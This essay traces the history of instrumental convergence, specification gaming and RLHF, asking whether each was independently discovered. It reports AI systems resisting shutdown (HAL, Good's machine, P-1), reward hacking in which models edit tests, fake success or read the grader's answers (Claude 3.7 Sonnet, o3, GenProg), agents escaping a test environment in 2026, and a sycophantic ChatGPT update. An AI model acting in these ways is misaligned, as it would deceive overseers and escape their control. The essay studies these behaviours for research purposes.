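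Yudkowsky also argued briefly that a typical goal is more likely to succeed if the future contains a capable agent that shares it. The simplest way for a machine to ensure this is to survive and become more capable. Its own survival is not essential, because a newcomer from another star with the same goals would do just as well. Bostrom later made a very similar point, that keeping one's goals can matter more than surviving.

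Yudkowsky also stated exceptions. A machine that can permanently achieve its goal has no reason to survive afterwards, and a machine whose goal is to destroy itself has no reason to survive at all. His list of subgoals to avoid included preserving the machine's current goals and turning human bodies into computing material.

Yudkowsky had therefore reached the general claim and some of the argument for it well before Omohundro. But it was not his central message, as Patinkin's test requires for crediting someone with a developed theory. The discussion takes up about three pages of a near-book-length work on how to design a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky wrote that convergent subgoals are "not a killer problem", since a machine with the right supergoals would not pursue a subgoal that defeated them. He listed three uses for the concept: predicting what a machine would do if its designers had failed,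 showing that some useful behaviours need no special design, and suggesting which actions programmers should teach a young AI to avoid. A reader could easily have finished the work without seeing convergence as a main reason to worry about AI.

Whether Omohundro got the general claim from Yudkowsky is uncertain. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers and benefits of advanced AI, published Yudkowsky's work. *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro 2007) reports that Omohundro was on the Institute's advisory board and had spoken at its conference that September. According to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey 2007), attendees discussed whether a superintelligent machine would turn the whole Earth into "computronium", or matter arranged for computing. In the acknowledgements of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro thanks Yudkowsky,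 among others, for discussing the ideas with him. He also thanks the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had both publicly praised Yudkowsky's 2001 work.

These contacts gave Omohundro several ways to hear the general claim, but they don't show that he heard it before he thought of it himself. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper from his conference talk, Omohundro derived four drives from von Neumann's economics: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Yudkowsky's section on convergent subgoals contains no such derivation. Omohundro most likely worked out his argument independently, in a community where the conclusion was already familiar. Notes from before he met anyone at the Institute could show whether he also reached the conclusion independently.

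This history also weakens the case that Bostrom needed Omohundro's work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both drew on discussions from the Extropians mailing list, a forum about future technology that started in 1991, and both used the paperclip example in 2003. Without Omohundro, Bostrom might have developed the general claim from Yudkowsky's version.

### Earlier examples in essays and fiction

Individual examples of the idea are much older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes a 1970 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good was responding to the suggestion that we could always cut the power to a dangerous machine. He wrote that the machine could recommend as its operators well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots so that nobody could switch it off. He explained how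 a machine might avoid being switched off, but not why machines with very different goals would all do so.

Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that spreads between computers and learns to improve itself. Muehlhauser attributes to the program the convergent goals of self-preservation and resource acquisition. It fakes its own death to gather strength in secret. The example is vivid, but a story about one machine doesn't establish that other machines would behave the same way.

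James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) matches the idea less well. Its scientists build an AI on an isolated space station to find out whether they could still switch it off, and they deliberately give it a survival instinct, which instrumental convergence doesn't require. Hogan consulted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, while writing the book.

Minsky is also the reputed source of the best early example. A machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the task. This illustrates convergence better than the paperclip story because the computers are only a means to the machine's goal.

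The example's origin is hard to establish. Yudkowsky published a version in 2001, two years before Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credited it to Minsky in the second edition of their AI textbook. Drexler recalled in 2015 that Minsky had been using it by about 1990, but a memory that old is weak evidence for a date. Drexler had been Minsky's doctoral student, so he could have passed the example from Minsky to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky described mistakes of this kind as among those people asked about most often, which suggests that he was repeating an example already in circulation.

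Even these examples may not be fully independent. Good and Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. HAL explains that the mission is too important to let them jeopardize it. The film had shown this example of instrumental self-preservation to a mass audience before Good's essay or either novel appeared.

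### Similar ideas outside AI safety

Philosophers made the general claim about people long before anyone applied it to machines. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the "present means, to obtain some future apparent good", and argued that people seek ever more power to secure what they already have. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described "primary goods", such as income and liberties, that a rational person wants whatever their other goals are. Someone who knew either work would have needed only to replace the person with a machine to reach the claim about AI. Hobbes and Rawls may therefore be a common source for later authors, especially Bostrom, who is a philosopher.

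A closer match in computing came from Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv in 2005. They were looking for something that an artificial agent could usefully maximize when it has no particular task. Their answer was "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

$$E=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S$ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and $I$ is the amount of information the actions carry about the result. The agent's empowerment is the highest value of $I$ it could reach by varying how it chooses its actions. In a world without chance, this is the base-two logarithm of the number of distinguishable results it can bring about. An agent that can bring about eight results has an empowerment of 3 bits, while one that has been switched off has 0 bits because only one result is possible.

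A machine that maximized empowerment would avoid being switched off and try to gain control of its surroundings. Klyubin and colleagues drew on biology and information theory, and there is no known link between their work and Yudkowsky's or Omohundro's. Klyubin and colleagues had independently reached an important premise, that control over the future is useful for many purposes. But they proposed empowerment as a goal for designers to build into machines. They did not argue that machines with other goals would seek it on their own, or that this would be dangerous.

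The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer published a related idea in 2013. In their simulations, a force pushed systems towards states with a greater variety of possible future paths. One system balanced a pole upright on a moving cart without being instructed to. This is a weaker match for instrumental convergence, because they assumed a tendency to keep options open, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom tried to derive one from other goals. The 2013 paper also appeared after Bostrom's, so its independence is less certain.

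The table gives the candidates in order of date, with the highest level each one reached.

| Date | Who | Level reached | Known links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1651, 1971 | Hobbes; Rawls | General claim, about people | Possible common source for later philosophers |
| 1970 | Good | Instance | Advised on *2001*, as Minsky did |
| 1977 | Ryan | Instance, in fiction | None known |
| 1979 | Hogan | Partial instance, since the survival instinct is built in | Consulted Minsky |
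| By about 1990 | Minsky | Instance | Taught Drexler, who later praised Yudkowsky's work |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | General claim and short argument | Extropians list; Singularity Institute |
| 2003 | Bostrom's paperclip paper | Instance | Extropians list |
| 2005 | Klyubin and colleagues | Related premise, with a formal measure | None known |
| 2007–2008 | Omohundro | Developed argument | Singularity Institute; Yudkowsky; Shulman |
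| 2012 | Bostrom | Refined argument | Cites Omohundro, Shulman and Yudkowsky |
| 2013 | Wissner-Gross and Freer | Related premise, with a formal model | Published after Omohundro and Bostrom |

### Formal results

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to prove a version of Omohundro's claim about resources. Their model divides the world into regions. The agent assigns a utility to each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total. Some regions contain resources that the agent can extract without a permanent loss, just as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them.

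Let $u$ be the best total the agent can achieve in all other regions without resources from region $i$, and let $v$ be a higher total that it can achieve there with them. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference that the state of region $i$ itself can make to the agent's utility. If

$$v > u+\Delta_i$$

then every optimal strategy includes extracting resources from region $i$. Suppose that the resources would raise the total elsewhere from 100 to 130. An agent that cares about region $i$ by at most 20 will certainly extract some. If it cares by up to 40, the theorem no longer guarantees this. Humans might live in region $i$, and an agent that is indifferent to them has $\Delta_i=0$.

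The authors admit that their theorems are not mathematically difficult. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. It therefore supports the claim about resources much better than the claim about shutdown.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about which choices are best under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. For example, a machine might have to choose between shutdown, which leads to one final state, and staying on, which lets it reach any of three others. If four different rewards are assigned to these states in every possible order, then in three quarters of the cases the highest reward goes to a state that requires staying on, so the best policy is usually to stay on. The theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated environments with the right kind of symmetry. However, the share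 of possible rewards that favour staying on is not the probability that a trained system will do so, because developers don't choose rewards at random.

Both groups cite Omohundro and Bostrom and build on their work. The groups' results show what follows from certain assumptions, but not that someone else would have made the informal argument if its originators hadn't.

### Whether the claim is true

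Agreement among the people who reached this conclusion is only weak evidence that it is correct, because most of them belonged to one community or drew on earlier members of it. They also tended to assume that an advanced AI would be an agent that consistently pursues a goal, and if that assumption is wrong, they could all be wrong.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has established the version of the claim needed to predict catastrophe. Thorstad separates three claims:

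- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom moves directly from the first claim to the second. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI systems would disempower humanity therefore has to show that the systems would care too little about the consequences to hold back.

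This is a good objection to any argument that stops at usefulness. It is consistent with the inequality above, in which an agent that cares enough about a region may leave its resources alone. Much then depends on how likely developers are to build agents that care too little. Thorstad thinks that current examples of misdirected goals come nowhere near showing that this is likely, since many involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that the model could recognize the moral problem, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act.

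Evidence for the second claim has grown since Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026. In August, researchers from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an OpenAI evaluation in which the company had unintentionally given AI agents tasks with no legitimate solution. Hundreds of the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked outside computers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, and not only because it would help them cheat. This is Goal Pursuit in real systems, but it is far from disempowering humanity, so the strongest claim remains unproven.

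### A verdict for each level

Individual examples of instrumental convergence are a case of multiple discovery. HAL, Good's machine and Ryan's program all try to avoid being switched off, and a novelist who needed a dangerous computer could easily have invented another. Some of these examples may have influenced others, but no one person was essential, because plenty of examples would remain without any one of them.

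The general claim was probably replaceable too, though the evidence is weaker. Yudkowsky published it in 2001, and Omohundro may have reached it independently by 2007. Klyubin and colleagues came close in 2005 without any known contact with either. Hobbes and Rawls had already made similar claims about people, so a later author would mainly have needed to see that those claims also applied to machines.

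The developed argument comes closer to having a single discoverer. Yudkowsky had a short version, but only Omohundro is known to have derived the drives from self-improvement and the expected utility theorem without following an earlier author. Bostrom's argument relies on fewer assumptions and is easier to defend, but he had Omohundro's papers to work from. If Omohundro had never written them, Yudkowsky's three pages would have been the most likely starting point for someone else.

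None of the formal results is an independent discovery of the whole idea. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, like Turner and colleagues, started from the informal claim and tried to prove parts of it. Klyubin and colleagues developed their mathematics separately, but for a different purpose.

Yudkowsky used the term "convergent subgoals", then Omohundro used "drives", and then Bostrom used "instrumental convergence". The field would have had a name for the idea without Bostrom, although "drives" might have led more readers to picture machines with animal urges.

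## Specification gaming: examples found before and outside AI safety

The idea of specification gaming, unlike that of instrumental convergence, came from experiments that went wrong. Researchers in several fields saw programs get excellent scores while failing at the intended task, long before anyone had warned them to expect it. Other people later collected the examples, stated the general claim and named it. These contributions came decades apart, so the people who stated the general claim might have been harder to replace than those who observed the examples.

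### Five early cases

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, built a program called Eurisko to invent useful heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko kept a score of each heuristic's worth and a record of which heuristic had created each new concept. During one run in the early 1980s, Lenat noticed that a new heuristic's score kept rising although it did nothing useful. The heuristic was finding the most highly valued concepts and entering its own name as their creator. Some thirty years later, Armstrong repeated the story in *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a list for AI safety readers.

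Lenat's better-known success with Eurisko is a less clear example, because the program did what Lenat wanted. It won a war game tournament two years in a row by exploiting loopholes the organizers hadn't intended, for instance by building a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships.

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published his work on simulated creatures, which he bred by copying the most successful ones with random changes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Sims scored the creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movements, but they became tall and rigid, and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls. Some creatures also somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed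 the problem by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt was evolving programs to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program sets the braking force on the two drums that hold the cable. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which earned a perfect score. Feldt published the work in 1998 and concluded that evolution could help engineers test software because it was good at finding bugs. His papers became early works in search-based software engineering.

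Also in 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute, a physics institute in Copenhagen, described an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles, collecting a reward each time it turned towards the destination. David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar problem with a soccer-playing robot. They rewarded it for touching the ball, so it stood next to the ball and vibrated.

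Both stories reached Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved in 1999 which bonuses are safe to add. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it is, and pay the agent

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

when it moves from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best. Suppose that $\gamma=1$ and that $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding from 100 metres away to 90 then pays 10, and riding back costs 10, so a full circle pays nothing. Under a scheme that pays for progress but charges nothing for retreat, each circle pays 10. One kind of specification gaming therefore had a formal theory, with a remedy, by the end of the 1990s.

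OpenAI's boat race, from December 2016, is the best-known case. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent that earned points in a racing game by hitting targets along the course, but never finished the race. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, write that it looped endlessly in a harbour and repeatedly set itself on fire. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute this to the kind of bonus Ng and his co-authors had warned about, which changes which behaviour is best.

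Of the people behind these five examples, only Amodei and Clark have a known connection to AI safety. Six months earlier, Amodei was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which discussed reward hacking at length. Lenat, Sims, Feldt and the two Copenhagen researchers worked in automated discovery, computer graphics, software engineering and physics. There is no sign that any of them learned from safety writers, who were very few at the time. If any one of these people had not made their discovery, someone else would still have seen a program game its objective within a few years.

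### Who collected the examples

For a long time, most such stories circulated by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues set out to record those from digital evolution, where researchers breed programs or simulated organisms. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists and received more than 90 submissions. The first version of their paper included 27 stories from the work of more than 50 researchers. Sims and Feldt are among the co-authors, so the accounts of their experiments are first-hand.

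Only about half of the paper is about specification gaming. Two of its four groups of stories fit the definition: cases where the experimenter measured the wrong thing, and cases where evolution exploited a bug. The other two groups cover legitimate solutions that were better than expected and evolved results that resembled biology.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* was written to save the stories before the people who remembered them retired, and to persuade biologists that digital evolution is more than "only a simulation". It was also meant to make other practitioners more cautious, but warning people about AI was not its main purpose. Elizabeth Ostrowski had suggested the idea in a laboratory at Michigan State University more than ten years earlier. The discussion mentions AI safety as a neighbouring field that could use the examples, and cites Amodei's paper and Bostrom's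 *Superintelligence*.

The catalogue therefore originated largely independently of AI safety, though interest in AI safety may have influenced its timing. Ostrowski's suggestion went unrealized for a decade, and the paper appeared just as that interest was growing. The stories are also weak evidence of how often gaming occurs, because the paper's authors had asked for surprises. They believe that the most common surprise in their field is researchers selecting for something other than what they intended, but they did not measure this.

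Several other people made lists at about the same time. AI Impacts published *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* on 11 February 2018. Three days later, Irpan (2018) published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, with examples that helped explain why a popular method of training agents so often fails. Catherine Olsson, then a researcher at Google, kept what Simonite (2018) calls a private zoo of AI bugs. "Today's algorithms do what you say, not what you meant," she told him. The writer Gwern Branwen had also been collecting cases. In April, Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind published *Specification Gaming Examples*, a master list that combined the existing collections, and invited readers to send in more examples.

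| List | Date | Purpose | Known links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | About 2015 | Show safety readers how AI could misbehave | Branwen took part in the discussion below it |
| Branwen | Grew over several years | Replace a legend with real cases | Cites Lehman and colleagues |
| Olsson | Private, by 2018 | Personal collection | Shares an example with Armstrong |
| AI Impacts | 11 February 2018 | Record unexpected solutions | None known |
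| Irpan | 14 February 2018 | Explain failures of reinforcement learning | None known before Krakovna used it |
| Lehman and colleagues | March 2018 | Preserve stories and persuade biologists | None of the other compilers is an author |
| Krakovna | April 2018 | Help safety researchers | Drew on Branwen, Olsson, Irpan, and Lehman and colleagues |

Four lists appeared within eight weeks, though Krakovna's was not independent because she built it from the others. The best evidence of independence is that Irpan's and Lehman's lists drew on different sources. Irpan wrote that he mostly cited recent work from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, and apologized for missing older literature. Lehman and colleagues asked people in a different field for stories that went back to the 1990s. Both lists included Adrian Thompson's 1997 circuit, which worked only because of physical peculiarities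 of the chip it had evolved on. Irpan published first, so he didn't get the example from Lehman's paper. The obvious common source is Thompson's own article.

Krakovna's list is unusually useful for tracing ideas because she recorded the original source of each example and, in most cases, who supplied it. A later copy has 62 entries. She credits Lehman and colleagues with supplying 12, sometimes jointly with someone else, and cites their paper as the original source of two more. Branwen supplied or helped supply ten, and Irpan and Olsson two each.

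The original sources for 26 of the 62 entries date from 2015 or earlier. They come from about 20 researchers or teams, a few of whom supplied more than one example. Some of these people worked together, so their discoveries were not fully independent. But the discovery of specification gaming did not depend on the safety researchers who later made it famous.

Copying can also pass on a doubtful example. Armstrong had included a report that the AI in the video game *Elite Dangerous* was crafting superweapons. A commenter found a networking fault and no evidence that the AI had learned to exploit anything. The later copy of Krakovna's list still includes the story and credits it to Armstrong.

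A more extreme case is the story of an army neural network that supposedly learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen gathered versions going back to 1992, in which the network detects clouds, shadows, or the way the film was developed. Dozens of people have told the story, but Branwen concluded that the event probably never happened and that the story may have started with a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Even if it were true, the story would illustrate biased training data rather than specification gaming, because the network's objective was suitable and the problem was in the photographs.

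### The general claim in other fields

The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the general claim to machines in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. His example was a machine trained to win war games. If the rules for scoring a win differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that achieved a "nominal victory on points" but destroyed the country. Such a machine would satisfy its literal objective but not its designer's intention. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had discussed, published a rebuttal the same year, denying that a machine has any will of its own.

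Several social scientists reached a related conclusion in the 1970s. In "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr observed, for example, that universities hope for good teaching but reward professors for research. He thought one cause was a fascination with objective measures, which leads managers to reward whatever they can count.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made his point about monetary policy in the same year. The authorities had noticed stable statistical relationships involving the money supply and hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart remarked that such a regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any measure that fails when it becomes a target. His original claim was narrower and doesn't require anyone to cheat, because a statistical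 relationship can break down when banks and borrowers respond to the new policy.

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued in the mid-1970s that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will distort both the number and the activity it measures. Test scores, for instance, may be a fair guide to what pupils know until schools teach mainly to the test.

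Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell worked on different problems and published in different places. None of them is known to have got the idea from another or from Wiener. This is much better evidence of independent discovery than the lists of AI examples, because all three men stated a general claim.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the problem a mathematical form in 1991. Suppose an employee spends $x$ hours on work the employer can measure and $y$ hours on work that the employer can't. The employee's effort has a cost $C$ that depends only on the total time. If the employer pays a salary $s$ plus a bonus of $b$ for each measured hour, the employee is left with

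$$s+bx-C(x+y)$$

Whenever $b$ is positive, the employee does best by setting $y$ to zero, whatever the total hours worked. With a bonus of $5 an hour, moving ten hours from unmeasured to measured work earns an extra $50 for no extra effort. If $b$ is zero, the employee has no reason to neglect either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. An employer who needs both kinds of work may therefore do better to pay a flat salary, provided the employee will work reasonable hours without a bonus.

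Rudner and Toner compare AI systems with such employees, and the comparison fits well where an objective omits something the designer cares about. But the remedy would not work for the agent in the boat race. An employee on a flat salary may still do good work, whereas that agent's behavior depended entirely on reward. The examples from social science also assume that people usually understand what the organization wants, but Sims's creatures could not understand what he wanted, so they couldn't have chosen to respect it.

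Researchers who evolved programs had also begun to generalize. In 1999 Marc Schoenauer and three co-authors published "Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers". A fitness function is the score by which evolution selects programs. Schoenauer's team had used a standard criterion to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and evolution produced high-scoring arrangements that an expert considered absurd. Their title makes the general claim that evolution will expose the faults in a score.

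Safety researchers knew much of this older work. Readers of Armstrong's list quickly pointed out that the problem was known as Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. Safety researchers therefore probably took part of their general claim from economics and psychology. That makes those who repeated it look replaceable, but it also means that their agreement with Goodhart and Campbell does not count as another independent discovery.

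### What safety researchers added

The most distinctive addition was the prediction that an objective that works well for a weak system may fail for a stronger one, because only the stronger one can find the loophole. Krakovna and colleagues concluded from this that specifying the task correctly can matter more as algorithms improve. Branwen made the same point and added that the change may be abrupt.

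Campbell's claim sounds similar, but it concerns pressure, such as higher stakes for a school, while the prediction about AI concerns skill and holds even if nobody changes the objective or the reward. Wiener came closer in 1960, when he argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and may therefore be both effective and dangerous. He saw that a more capable machine could do more harm with a bad objective, but he did not clearly say that an objective that had passed its tests might fail just because the machine improved.

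Yudkowsky made an early version of that argument in a 2008 book chapter. He imagined a machine trained to value smiling human faces, which might behave well in testing and then, once it was powerful enough, fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Bostrom developed similar examples in 2014. Amodei and his co-authors wrote in 2016 that they expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Yudkowsky has the best claim to priority among these writers, but the problem could also be discovered without theoretical work like his.

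Sims had run into a small version of this problem in 1994. His simulator calculated movement by a simple method that was accurate enough for ordinary swimming. But when creatures twitched small body parts very fast, the errors accumulated and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator had seemed fine until evolution produced these creatures. Anyone who thought about a few cases like this could have predicted that better optimizers would find more such flaws.

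In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested the prediction by training agents of varying ability on nine flawed reward functions. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and did worse at the real task, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. Steinhardt had co-written the 2016 paper with Amodei, so this was a test of the safety field's own claim, not another independent discovery of it.

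Krakovna and colleagues also drew attention to reward tampering, in which a system interferes with whatever represents its objective. For example, a very advanced AI might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value. There were earlier examples of reward tampering too, though nobody had used them to make the general point. Eurisko's self-promoting heuristic altered the records that determined credit. GenProg was supposed to repair faulty programs so that they produced the right output. One of its candidate programs deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

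The name was the easiest part of the idea to replace, as different researchers used different terms. Bostrom used "perverse instantiation", Amodei and colleagues "reward hacking", and Krakovna "specification gaming". Lehman and colleagues first called their examples "selection gone wild". In a later version they used "misspecified fitness functions" and mentioned that safety researchers spoke of reward hacking. This revision suggests that the safety field's vocabulary was spreading into a field that had already made the observations.

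### Would engineers have met the problem anyway?

By 2025 the developers of leading AI models could hardly avoid encountering specification gaming, because they were training models to write code and often used automated tests to judge whether it was correct. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the exact values needed to pass a test instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes edited the test. In March, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned during training to exit a program with a success code before the tests could run.

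In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it found and returned the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing system. The consequences were more serious in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

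The argument that events would have forced the discovery rests on commercial incentives. A company can't sell a coding assistant for long if the assistant fakes its test results, because customers who find broken code will complain. The engineers would then have to find out why a model with excellent scores was doing bad work. They could do this without being specialists or having read Bostrom. One hobbyist, for example, rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

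GenProg strengthens this case, since its developers ran into very similar problems by 2013 without any known help from safety writers. When they used it to repair a sorting program and checked only that the output was in order, it changed the program to return an empty list. When they limited how much processor time a program could use, it produced programs that slept forever. An engineer who had seen these results would not have been surprised by a language model that cheated on its tests.

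Public complaints can also expose a badly chosen reward. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People using the updated version found it so flattering that they complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Some of its own testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had released the update because its measurements looked good. The safety literature was available to the company but did not prevent the mistake.

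However, the recent reports are poor evidence of what would have happened without that literature. METR exists to look for dangerous behaviour, and Amodei runs Anthropic. Baker had led OpenAI's earlier hide-and-seek experiment, whose exploits appear on Krakovna's list. New engineers are no longer independent either. Hasegawa-Johnson's *Reward Hacking*, the slides for an AI course at the University of Illinois, presents the topic right after the advantages of reinforcement learning. A student who later recognizes the problem at work will have learned about it from the course.

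Researchers can also meet a problem without recognizing it as a general one. Lehman and colleagues write that gaming was common knowledge among experienced researchers in their field but absent from its academic literature. The researchers usually fixed the bug and carried on, because the gaming was irrelevant to the question they were studying. A company under pressure to release a product might do the same for years. Feldt and Schoenauer did generalize from their cases, but both saw gaming mainly as a way to debug software or scores, and neither is known to have warned that stronger systems would be harder to control.

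People also learn little from events when the failure is hard to see. Rudner and Toner note that simple kinds of gaming usually become obvious before anyone deploys the system, while subtler ones may appear only after a long time or at a large scale. They give the example of an Amazon tool that rated job applicants by their similarity to people the company had already hired. Engineers took several months to discover that it was marking down résumés containing words such as "women's". If a capable model exploited a flaw its graders had missed, it would receive a high score and nobody would complain.

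Engineers would almost certainly have encountered specification gaming by 2025 without any safety literature, and the makers of coding models would have had to treat it as a recurring problem. It is much less certain that they would have started looking for hidden cases as early, because such cases cause no visible failure that would force anyone to look.

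## Research methods that several groups found

A research method usually leaves better evidence of its origins than an argument does. Its developers publish dated experiments and code, and most of them explain in a related-work section whose method they started from. At least two groups published each of the four methods below, so all four look like independent discoveries. For some of them, the developers' own accounts of earlier work change that conclusion.

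### Learning a reward from human preferences

One remedy for specification gaming is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns its objective from people's judgements of its behaviour.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict the answers. The agent then learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly, which produced new clips for people to compare. If $r(A)$ is the total reward the model assigns to clip $A$, it predicts that a person will prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability

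$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

If two clips have the same total reward, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's total is higher by 2, the model predicts that people will choose it about 88% of the time. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula.

The basic method was six years old by then. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a version in which an expert ranked an agent's demonstrations and the agent learned from the rankings. Schoenauer had co-written the 1999 paper on evolution as a debugger of fitness functions, so he already knew what could go wrong with a hand-written score. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a method based on comparing short stretches of behaviour, which they tested with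 simulated answers instead of real people.

Christiano and colleagues built their method for learning from human preferences on earlier work. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. Their success is therefore no evidence that Akrour or Wilson was replaceable. Wilson's paper might be evidence that Akrour was, but it came out a year after Akrour's first paper on the subject, from 2011, so it may not have been independent either.

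The 2017 version differed mainly in scale. Akrour's team had worked on small problems and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by hand. Christiano's team used deep neural networks, which let them train agents on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. They also asked people to compare short clips, while Akrour's team had used whole runs. This gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

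The same summer, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley published a way to learn a reward for simulated driving from people's comparisons. They relied on hand-designed features, so their work is closer to Akrour's and Wilson's than to Christiano's. Several academic groups could evidently produce the general method, but no other group is known to have scaled it up by 2017.

### Christiano's estimate and the replies

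In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. Few people, then, were about to try it. But he thought it became "increasingly overdetermined" that others would try it as RLHF grew more important commercially. His wild guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

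Christiano expected that John Schulman, more than anyone else, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano believed his team had built ChatGPT. If RLHF had never been developed, Christiano thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, rather than that nobody tried it.

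Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. He pointed out that the only lab focused on making AI more capable that had set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He considered Schulman a poor example too, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Habryka would have given more weight to RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano had not influenced.

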